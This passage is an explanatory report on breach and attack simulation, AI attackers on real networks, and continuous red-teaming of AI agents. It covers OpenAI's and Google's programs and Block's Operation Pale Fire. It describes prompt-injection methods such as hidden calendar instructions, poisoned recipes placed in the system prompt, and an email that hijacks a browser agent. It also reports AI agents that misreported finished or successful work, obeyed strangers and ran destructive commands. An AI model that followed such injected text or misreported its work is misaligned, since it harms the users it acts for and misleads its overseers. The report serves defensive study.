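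None of this evidence isolates the effect of BAS. The Ponemon figure covers a family of tools, and the survey covers two products used together, either of which could explain the improvement. Companies that buy BAS probably also spend more on other security measures.

Most independent work on BAS examines the method rather than whether it reduces breaches. SAIBERSOC is designed to benchmark security teams by how they handle inserted attacks. A MITRE offshoot has run ATT&CK-based attacks against commercial security products and published what each product did, without giving overall scores. Such work supports the idea that simulated attacks can be used to distinguish good detection from bad. It is much harder to measure whether companies that use BAS suffer fewer breaches. The case for BAS rests more on the mechanism, which any company can easily check by seeing whether a simulated attack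 triggers an alert.

### The ARTEMIS study

A BAS script follows a fixed plan, so it can't find a route that nobody has written down. An AI attacker, a language model with hacking tools and a goal, can find such a route because it uses the result of each step to choose what to try next.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025) was the first thorough comparison of AI attackers and human professionals on a live network. The target was a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The university scanned the network for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for repairs.

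Ten security professionals each received $2,000 and an ordinary student account, and had four days to do at least ten hours of work. Together they found 49 different valid vulnerabilities. Despite the monthly scans, each tester found at least one critical flaw, the kind that gives an attacker control of a system. Most of the 49 vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two testers, so a single tester would have missed the great majority.

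The researchers gave the same task to six existing AI agents and their own, ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is a harness in which a supervisor model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to other models, up to eight at a time. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The team ran two configurations of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and scored only the first ten hours. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work.

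Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. The severity points ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical vulnerability. The complexity points combined *D*, for how hard the flaw was to find, with *E*, for how hard it was to exploit:

- If the participant exploited the flaw, complexity = *D* + *E*.
- If the participant only confirmed that it existed, complexity = *D* − 0.2*E*.

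A participant's total was the sum of their scores for all findings. Oddly, a tester who confirms a flaw but doesn't exploit it loses more points under this formula the harder the exploit would have been. The formula also deducts nothing for false reports.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
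| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11. The researchers chose to reward complexity more than an ordinary penetration test would, but the ranking doesn't depend much on that choice. On severity alone this version of ARTEMIS would still have come second, and on complexity alone it would have come third.

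The study's summary gives the cost of an AI attacker as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both AI figures cover only the charges for using the models, not the people who supervised them or checked their reports.

ARTEMIS's reports would have needed considerable checking. Five of the 11 from its GPT-5 version were wrong, while 69 of the professionals' 71 were valid. In one, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had rejected the login and sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed, but ARTEMIS took the accompanying code for success.

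ARTEMIS was generally poor with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of certain Windows machines through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported some minor faults in the same page and moved on. Working through text commands did help it elsewhere. On one old server, the professionals gave up when their browsers would not load the page, but ARTEMIS connected without a browser and got in.

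The study also gives a small reason for caution about laboratory tests. On Cybench, a benchmark of self-contained hacking problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in the simpler harness CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university's network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Each network score comes from a single run, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but the benchmark results did not predict a gap at all. Two other products, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal.

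During every ARTEMIS run, a member of the research team followed the agent's actions and could stop it at any time, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network for trouble. The precaution was reasonable because even scanning a large network can overload services that people are using. No agent went beyond its permitted targets.

However, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that the university's defenses would normally have blocked. The study therefore measured how well the attackers found weaknesses, not whether anyone would have caught the attackers. BAS does almost the reverse, using known attacks to test the response.

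### AI attackers in late 2026

The ARTEMIS scores are now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress by how long human experts need for the security tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows about sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the projection.

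The clearest evidence of AI models' current ability to attack networks came on December 1, 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with the NCSC's advice. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Zero Energy had much better security and no deliberate way in.

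Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

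For BAS, how the models succeeded matters more than how often. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. In 2026 attackers still mostly use known techniques, as the NCSC's November warning indicates, but it is hard to assume they will keep doing so when a few hundred dollars can buy original research.

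The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public could do with them. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. It had automated controls but no security team watching, so the models did not have to avoid being noticed by human defenders.

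*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite." Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

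Criminals can't normally use the strongest models without safeguards, but they may soon be able to use similarly capable ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, and that users can easily get around the downloadable models' safeguards. If that lag held, a model able to break into Zero Energy would be available to anyone during 2027. AISI cautions that the estimate may not apply to the most recent jumps in ability.

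Defenders can use the same abilities to test their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a replica of the institute's research platform, with no real data in it. The AI attackers started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach things a researcher should not see. One model found a chain of five steps that led to other users' work and data, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The fault also existed in the live platform, and they have since fixed it.

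As in the ARTEMIS study, checking the reports took a lot of work. When the institute asked a model only to read the platform's source code, the model produced the most warnings labeled "high" or "critical," but experienced engineers found that many were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time. Letting the model attempt the attack was more useful, because a successful attempt proves that the weakness can be exploited.

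This exercise also covered detection, which ARTEMIS and Zero Energy left out. The replica had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the AI attackers' activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over other accounts' credentials.

AI attackers are less suited than scripts to the retest, the last step of the BAS cycle. A script does the same thing every night, so a changed result points to a change in the network. An AI attacker may take a different route each time. If it fails after a repair, the repair may have worked, or the attacker may not have tried that route again. An AI attacker also needs closer supervision than a script. Models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber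 attackers much more than defenders*.

The two methods can be combined fairly naturally. *COHORT* is designed for attacks already recorded, including those from red-team exercises, and an AI attacker's successful route can be recorded in the same way. AISI's five-step chain could become a fixed test that runs every night on the replica, long after engineers have repaired the fault.

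## Repeated simulated attacks on AI agents

An organization can test its own AI agent with the same cycle of attack, repair and retest that breach and attack simulation uses on a network. The results also fall into the same categories. For example, if the insurer's agent requests an improper refund and the payment system refuses, the result is "blocked." But agents differ from firewalls in ways that complicate almost every step.

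### What changes when the target is an agent

Prompt injection uses ordinary language, so an attacker can reword an attack indefinitely without changing its purpose. An agent that ignores one version may follow the next. A tester therefore needs many variants of each attack, because it is easy to make a fix that is too narrow, such as a filter that recognizes only the exact email used in the test. The same flexibility makes findings from one system useful for others. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) notes that an injection that works against one agent will often work against another with minor changes.

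The same email may hijack an agent on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in programming, which pass or fail without any change to the software. Developers can turn the randomness down, but *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on reproducing agents' failures, notes that models don't give exactly repeatable output even at the lowest setting. Results may also differ because an agent's tools read outside data that has changed since the first attempt.

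Repeating an attack matters most when testing a repair. If an attack works one time in ten and the repair does nothing, a single retest will still pass 90 percent of the time. The chance that *n* independent retests all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to about 4 percent at 30 retests. RAMPART, Microsoft's free testing framework for agents, therefore lets engineers run each test many times and set a pass mark. Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. That threshold might be acceptable for a minor fault, but it would also pass an agent that paid a fraudulent refund in one run out of five.

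In a simulated attack on a network, software can usually tell whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether a file reached an outside server. Some attacks on agents are equally easy to check, such as those that trigger a payment. For others, someone has to read the result and decide, for example, whether a vaguely worded reply revealed a customer's illness. Testers often give this job to another language model, known as a judge. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a Microsoft Research system that uses each result to choose its next attack. Independent reviewers mostly agreed with the system's judges about whether an attack had succeeded, but agreed less about the reasons and the severity. Changing the combination of attacking model and judge also changed which weaknesses the system found.

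When successful attacks are rare, one grading error can change the conclusion. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6 for *GPT-Red*, their paper on OpenAI's automated attacker. Only one attack was graded as successful, and a person who checked it found that it had failed.

Repairs can also be harder. The insurer's analyst fixed a broken alert rule in a morning, but a weakness in a model may require retraining, which normally only the developer can do. OpenAI and Google have both described how they combine repeated attacks with retraining.

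### OpenAI's program for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The agent may encounter hostile text in any email, document or website it opens while signed in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model by reinforcement learning to act as an automated attacker and search for such attacks. During training, the model tries many approaches and learns from the ones that earn a reward for hijacking the browser agent.

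The attacker can rehearse before it commits to an attack:

1. It writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

The record of the agent's reasoning is much more useful to the attacker than a pass or fail result. If the agent almost followed the instruction, the attacker can see where it stopped. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so it hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

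Earlier automated attackers mostly caused simple failures, such as making a model write a particular phrase or use one tool wrongly. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker could direct the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-team campaign or in outside reports.

In the published example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and followed its instructions. It sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

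OpenAI responded to the new class of attacks by training a new version of the agent's model, giving priority to attacks that still worked. It sent the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. Engineers can also use the records of successful attacks to find weaknesses in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions, and correct them without retraining. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can put it through the same process.

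The company published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so a reader can't tell whether the new model stopped a tenth of the attacks or nearly all of them. It also didn't report how many attacks it tried, how long the repair took, or whether the retrained agent became worse at legitimate work. That last omission matters because an agent could resist every malicious email by ignoring all requests in emails, including legitimate ones.

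OpenAI filled some of these gaps in July 2026, when it described a successor called GPT-Red. The company trains GPT-Red and several target models against each other. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful attack only if it changes nothing beyond what a real attacker could plausibly control, such as the body of one email. The targets earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so a target can't do well just by refusing to work.

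OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports results from a reconstruction of the public hijacking competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. But Wallace and colleagues warn that humans may still think of situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

The 0.05 percent failure rate given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only direct injections. Wallace and colleagues kept some of the strongest indirect attacks, and some entire sets of tasks, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model's average resistance on this held-out material ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent, depending on the test. Those figures are more relevant for someone deciding how far to trust an agent with strangers' email, but they don't measure the failure rate of a finished product. For instance, the researchers reran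 the competition without the safeguards that surround the model in use, which they say made the attacks more successful than real ones would be.

### Google's program for Workspace

Google puts more emphasis on collecting attacks and updating several safeguards. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company tests Gemini inside Workspace, its office applications, including Gmail and Docs.

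Google collects new attacks from four sources. Its human red teams attack its products, working from realistic user profiles. Its automated systems generate and revise attacks. Outside researchers report weaknesses through a rewards program, and some attend events where they can attack features before release. Google's staff also follow social media, press reports and blogs for attacks that others have made public.

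All of these attacks go into a shared catalogue. Staff first reproduce each attack and check whether it duplicates an existing entry. They then label its technique and possible harm, and assign it to a team. Without this work, the people who maintain an email filter might never hear about an attack that a colleague found in Docs.

Google then uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each attack. The company trains its defenses on some variants and tests them on others held back from training. A filter that has only memorized its training examples should do badly on the held-back variants.

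The type of repair depends on the defense:

| Defense | What Google changes |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as requiring user confirmation or removing unsafe links | Settings in a central system |
| Classifiers that look for malicious content | The classifier, by retraining it on the new variants |
| Language models used as a defense | The instructions given to the model |
| Gemini itself | The model, by training it to ignore malicious instructions in the data it reads |

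Changing the settings is the fastest option, and Google uses it for immediate threats. It may stop only a narrow set of attacks, but it gives the company time for retraining. Training Gemini can help in more situations, although Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers may still find new weaknesses in the trained model.

Finally, Google simulates attacks on several Workspace applications from start to finish, using a standard set of test material. It runs the attacks with and without a particular defense. Google published no figures, but suppose 12 of 200 attacks succeed without a new filter and 3 succeed with it. The filter probably helped, because nothing else changed. If 3 succeed either way, the other safeguards were already stopping everything the filter could stop. The filter might still be worth keeping in case one of them fails.

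Gavish reports that training made Gemini "significantly more adept" at ignoring injected instructions and reduced attack success, but does not say by how much. The main figure given is a 75 percent increase in the generation of attack data, which measures the supply of test material rather than the security of Workspace. Google also does not say how often it runs the full test or how long repairs take.

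The variants are all based on attacks in the catalogue, so a defense could do well against them and still fail against an unrelated approach. Google's earlier Gemini research showed how much worse a model can do once attackers adapt to it. The automated attackers and the outside researchers partly correct for the variants' limits by adding new attacks, but the published account doesn't show how well this works.

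### Do these programs test live deployments?

OpenAI and Google both repeat their attacks after release, so their programs count as continuous testing. It is less clear whether they test live deployments. OpenAI says its search targets agents "in production," but its attacker learns from a simulator. Google attacks real Workspace applications, or at least close copies of them, using standard test material rather than a customer's mailbox.

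This gap may be fairly small for Atlas. OpenAI controls the model and many of the safeguards, and these are the same for every user, so a weakness in the simulated agent will often exist in the real one. The remaining differences are in each user's accounts and habits.

The gap is much larger for the insurer. Its agent has its own instructions, its own access to claims records and a clerk who may not be paying attention. Neither OpenAI nor Google can test that combination from outside. Their programs can make the underlying model more resistant to attacks, which benefits customers, but they can't detect whether someone at the insurer has given the agent access to the wrong database.

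OpenAI has published one case in which an attack reached a live system. Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers, orders stock and sets prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a simulated copy to practice on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

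This result is good evidence that an attack developed on a close copy of an agent can work on the original. But the test covered only one agent, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts on the live system failed. The test was also possible because the stakes were low, whereas an insurer wouldn't let an automated attacker try to cancel real policies.

### Replicas, staging systems and live systems

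Realism and safety pull in opposite directions here. The closer a test is to real customers, the less a tester can safely try.

| Where the test runs | What is real | What testers can safely try | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Copied settings and safeguards, with invented customers | Almost anything, including large refunds | Recent changes to the live system |
| Staging system, where engineers try changes before release | The next version of the software, usually with test accounts | Most attacks, if payments and outgoing email are disconnected | The live system's permissions and staff |
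| Shadow mode | Real incoming messages, but software blocks the agent's outgoing actions | Attacks that reveal themselves by the first forbidden action | Anything that would have followed the blocked action |
| Live deployment | Everything | Attacks with goals that harm nobody | Attacks too dangerous to run |

A replica is worth attacking only if it responds realistically. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticizes earlier test environments that hide an attack in a fixed, prewritten tool response, because an agent's actions there have few of the effects they would have in a real system. DTap provides more than 50 simulated environments that testers can reset to a chosen state. Resetting is important because a successful attack changes the environment. If one test alters a customer's address and testers don't reset it, the next test will start from a different state and the two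 results won't be comparable.

Permissions are particularly easy to simulate poorly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that any roles or permissions in tests run with PyRIT, a Microsoft framework for writing automated attacks, are simulated and not enforced. A tester might tell a model that it may refund no more than £50 and then see whether an attack persuades it to promise more. This tests whether the model follows its instructions, but not whether the insurer's payment system would reject a larger refund.

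Microsoft recommends testing agents in a "purple environment," a system outside production with resources like those in production. Its own testing service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, shows how difficult this is to provide. The service's imitation tools can return invented data but can't yet copy the behavior of real tools. Microsoft also can't completely seal off the environment, so it restrains the attacks for safety, which makes the tests less realistic.

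Shadow mode is a useful compromise. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as running an agent on real inputs while blocking its effects on the outside world. The insurer could learn how its agent handles the strange, badly formatted messages that customers send, which no one would think to invent for a replica. But the agent would still read real private data, so the test records would need protection.

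*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) considers a similar choice in benchmarks of agents' security skills. Tests on live systems stay current, but are less safe and harder to compare over time. The paper suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison and adding a changing set drawn from current weaknesses. A company with an agent in use could sensibly adapt this by running most attacks on a replica and occasionally sending a harmless one through the live system, partly to check that the replica is still accurate.

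### What an organization can test for itself

An organization that only uses agents can't retrain the model, but it can narrow the agents' permissions, rewrite their instructions, add a filter or choose another model. It also knows when most of these things change, and each change is a reason to test again.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the provider, the instructions or the way the system selects documents changes, or when the documents get a major update. An agent also needs a retest whenever it gains a tool or permission. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends checking new documents for planted instructions and incorrect access permissions.

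Scheduled tests can catch changes that tests after known changes miss, such as a model update that the provider didn't announce. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sends 93 percent of support requests to the right place on Monday. By Wednesday, after an unannounced model update, the figure has dropped to 71 percent, and the company learns of the problem from angry customers. An agent's resistance to attack could drop in the same way, but attackers wouldn't alert the company.

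Advice on how often to test varies a lot. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with a test every quarter for high-risk agents and every six months for others, with extra tests after a new model or tool. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, the documentation for an open-source testing tool, suggests running existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly. The two schedules are compatible if the daily test is short and automatic and the quarterly test is a thorough exercise that people review. A quarterly test alone could leave a fault in place for three months, which is a long time for an agent that can pay out money.

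Microsoft recommends including both old and new attacks in each round and comparing the results with earlier ones. It describes a security regression, meaning a loss of security, in an agent that passed every original test but fails new ones after a model update. But the agent's security may not have got worse, because the old model might have failed the new attacks too. To tell whether it did, a team would need to run the new attacks on the old version or check whether attacks that used to fail now succeed.

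Regression tests make that comparison easier. A team keeps these tests, which are often based on past failures, and reruns them so that the faults can't return unnoticed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack a red team discovers into a regression test and requiring each new version of an agent to pass the full set. Microsoft designed RAMPART for this purpose. Engineers can add a test in the same change that gives an agent a new tool, and they treat a failed test like any other bug. Promptfoo can collect these tests automatically, using a setting described in its *Retry Strategy* that brings back cases a particular system failed before.

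A RAMPART test made from a finding covers the recorded attack and perhaps some variants, but a differently worded attack could exploit the same weakness. Microsoft's claim that such a finding is "permanently covered" is therefore too strong.

Randomness is also a problem for regression tests, and *Chronicle* offers a partial solution. Its software records the exchanges between the agent's program, the model and the tools during a failure. To test a repair, it runs the new code at selected points and uses the recorded responses everywhere else. When the researchers replayed six failures entirely from the records, each played out the same way all 20 times. Tests that ran new code at selected points also caught deliberately broken versions of the repairs.

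The insurer could use this method to check, for example, that its payment system still rejects a recorded request for a £400 refund. But a test that uses the old model's recorded responses can't show how a new model would respond to the same email, so the insurer has to run the new model several times to find out.

Several free tools, including RAMPART, can do parts of this work. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products, including garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, based on their documentation and release records. It does not test their performance.

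| Tool | Main use | What the insurer might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scans a model with a library of known attacks | Comparing two models before choosing one |
| PyRIT | Lets a security team write attacks, including ones that develop over a conversation | Searching for new weaknesses |
| Promptfoo | Tests a whole application, including on a schedule | Nightly tests and comparisons over time |
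| RAMPART | Turns attacks and past incidents into tests for engineers | Checking every change to the agent |

According to Microsoft (2024), PyRIT began in 2022 as scripts that the company's red team used. RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks but is meant for the engineers building an agent, while PyRIT is mainly for security researchers looking for unknown faults.

Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a testing tool can attack the real application, not only the model inside it, and which parts of the application the tool can reach. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* notes that customers can schedule attacks to run at set intervals after release, but the only agents the service supports are those on Microsoft's own platform. It doesn't support agents that control a browser or call a customer's own software functions, and its tests for leaked data and prohibited actions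 are in English and last a single turn. An insurer with Welsh-speaking customers and a refund tool that it built itself would need another way to test those parts of its agent.

The default settings also need attention. One of Promptfoo's examples raises an alarm only when more than 15 percent of attacks succeed. In a run of 60 attacks, nine could succeed without an alarm, even if one of them sent someone's medical history to a stranger. Promptfoo recommends adjusting the limit to the risk and tracking each category of attack separately. For the worst outcomes, the insurer should probably investigate every successful attack.

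### The cycle at the insurer

The insurer builds a replica with 200 invented customers, each with a different meaningless code word in their record. It then assembles 40 test emails from published collections and its own past failures. An attack succeeds if one customer's code word appears in a draft to somebody else, or if the payment system receives a request for a refund nobody is owed. Ordinary code can check both, so the insurer doesn't need a model to judge the results. Every night, software sends each email 20 times and resets the replica after each run.

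In November the developer releases a new version of the model, and the insurer tries it on the replica before changing the live system. That night, one email causes the new version to put another customer's code word in the draft in 6 of 20 runs. The old version had resisted this email every night for a month, so the change is unlikely to be chance. To check that nothing else in the replica has changed, an analyst runs the email 20 more times on the old version, and the attack fails every time.

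The insurer reports the problem to the developer and postpones the update. Meanwhile, its engineers notice that the agent can look up any customer's record, although it rarely needs any but the sender's. They restrict the lookup tool to the sender's record and test the new model again. This time no code word reaches a draft. The logs show that the agent still requested the wrong record in 5 of the 20 runs, but the tool blocked each request. The restriction stops the attack, even though the new model is about as easy to trick as before. The blocked requests didn't trigger an alert, so the team adds one.

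The analyst also sends 100 ordinary requests to see whether the restriction has broken anything. Four fail, all from people who have permission to manage a relative's policy. The engineers add those permissions to the customer records and repeat the attacks and the ordinary requests. The analyst then generates 25 rewordings of the original email and adds them to the nightly tests.

Once the new model and the restriction are in use, an authorized tester sends one harmless email to the insurer's real inbox to try to extract a code word from an invented customer's record on the live system. If the code word appears in the draft that reaches the clerk, the restriction worked on the replica but is not working on the live system.

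## What tests inside organizations find that laboratory tests miss

The insurer's live test email checks one restriction that its engineers already understood, whereas Block, the financial technology company behind Square and Cash App, attacked its own agent without knowing what would fail. Block's account of the exercise, Operation Pale Fire, is one of the most detailed public accounts of an attack on an AI agent inside a working company. It is especially useful because Block also explains what went wrong for the attackers.

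### Operation Pale Fire

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes an exercise against Goose, an open-source agent the company developed. Employees use Goose for programming and for everyday tasks such as rearranging a calendar. It connects to other products through add-ons called extensions and can run commands on the user's laptop. The red team wanted to learn how an attacker could use Goose to compromise Block's employees, so they posed as outsiders trying to get a data-stealing program onto an employee's laptop. They modeled the program on malware that Block's threat analysts had recently seen, so the exercise also tested whether the company's defenders would notice it.

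In the first campaign, the team sent employees calendar invitations containing hidden instructions. If an employee asked Goose about the day's meetings, Goose would read the instructions. After about five days, no laptop had contacted the team's server. Employees could choose among many models, and the team had tuned its instructions for one of them. The calendar extension also changed during the exercise, after which Goose often looked up the wrong dates and missed the invitation.

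ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, a summary of a talk about the exercise, adds that the team had rehearsed on calendars with two or three entries, while employees' calendars typically had eight to ten. Google also limited the team to about 50 invitations a day. The team hadn't reached this limit in rehearsal because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organization.

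The second campaign used recipes, which are saved workflows that Goose users share. The team hid instructions in a recipe and sent new invitations with links to the recipe and a video meeting. Employees came to the meeting, where the team presented slides as if it were an internal training session and showed them how to run the recipe. Several requests reached the team's server, but a typo stopped the data-stealing program from running. ZenML reports that Goose had corrected the typo on its own in rehearsal, so nobody had noticed it.

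For the third campaign, the team contacted Goose's developers through public channels and pretended to have found a bug. An employee ran the recipe that supposedly demonstrated it, and the data-stealing program ran on the employee's laptop.

Shortly afterwards, Block's monitoring detected the program's unusual behavior. Because that behavior triggered the alerts, Block caught the attack only after the hidden instructions had worked. The defenders isolated the affected machine and worked with the red team to trace what had happened.

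Block then changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown outsiders no longer appear automatically. Goose now shows users a recipe's instructions when they load it, and removes the kind of hidden text the team had used. Block also added a detector for prompt injection, improved its records of what agents do, and wrote new procedures for responding to attacks on agents.

Block gives no dates for the exercise, and other accounts disagree about when it took place. ZenML puts it in fall 2024, before Goose became open source, but also mentions employees using Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic did not release until February 2025. Conference Intel's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* (2026), a listing for the talk, also implies that the exercise came before the public release. That timing is hard to reconcile with the third campaign, in which the team posed as a member of the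 public already using Goose. Bhardwaj's *Operation Pale Fire* gives January 2026, which may be when Block published its account.

The recipes are the best evidence of when the successful attack happened. *A Recipe for Success* (Scarlett, 2025) presented them on the Goose project's blog in May 2025, so the attack most likely happened that year, probably no earlier than the spring. Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but the mistakes around the model are less outdated.

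### Excessive permissions

Every copy of Goose came with the tool for running commands. Programmers need it, but an employee who only asks about meetings doesn't. The calendar attack would have failed without it. ZenML reports that Block later limited which commands Goose could run, because not all users needed the full range.

Block also audited Goose's extensions by checking what each one could do, without staging an attack. It found one that could share documents with people outside the company. An attacker could have used that extension to take data without installing malware.

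In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents with almost no limits on what they could do. The agents had real email accounts, a chat server and file storage, and they could run any command on their own machines. They ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

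In the eleven case studies, some agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. An operator who relied on the agent's reports would have missed those failures.

Shapira and colleagues ran an exploratory study to establish that such failures can happen, and they report no failure rates. They had no comparison group, such as agents with tighter permissions, so the study can't show how many of the failures came from the permissions and how many from the models. It took place in a laboratory, not a company, and the researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Some companies will ignore that advice too, but the results are weaker evidence about companies that follow it.

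Excessive permissions can be dangerous even without an attacker. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that came across many stuck programs during internal use. The model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on that part of the system. The command happened to time out before it ran, but the model's permissions would not have prevented the damage.

### Unexpected links between products

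Google Calendar allowed an outsider to put an event on an employee's calendar without sending an email. An unexpected event is a nuisance when only people read the calendar. But once Goose, an AI agent that ran commands on a laptop, could read it too, the outsider could use the event to give Goose instructions. Neither product was malfunctioning, and a test of either one alone could easily have missed the problem.

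The invitations also bypassed Block's email filters because they arrived without an email. ZenML reports that outsiders must now send an email first, and the employee has to accept it before the event appears. This lets the ordinary phishing filters inspect the invitation.

The video meeting exploited another weakness, which had nothing to do with AI. Google Meet notified hosts when outsiders joined, but gave employees little indication that they were joining an outsider's meeting. This made a poisoned recipe look like it came from a colleague.

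A model developer can't test every such combination. Bhardwaj counts more than 3,000 tools that can connect to Goose, which makes about 4.5 million possible pairs. Block's red team could narrow the search by finding out which extensions employees commonly used and which of those brought in text from outside. A company can easily get this information, which is nearly impossible for an outside laboratory to guess.

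### Trust in internal content

Most of the laboratory attacks described earlier arrive in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and models learn to give such text low priority. The recipe attack avoided this defense because Goose added the recipe's text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's request. A model that applied these priorities perfectly would therefore have been more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

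Employees also had understandable reasons to trust the recipe. Some came across it in what looked like an internal training session. The employee on the development side received it from a stranger, but people who investigate bugs have to open the files that reproduce them. Showing the recipe's instructions on screen should help both groups if they read them.

In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents shared chat channels with their owners, other people and sometimes each other. In the case studies, some people impersonated someone else, and some agents passed unsafe practices to other agents. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed name as proof of authority. A model reading a chat may have little else to judge by unless the software checks the sender's account and passes the result to the model.

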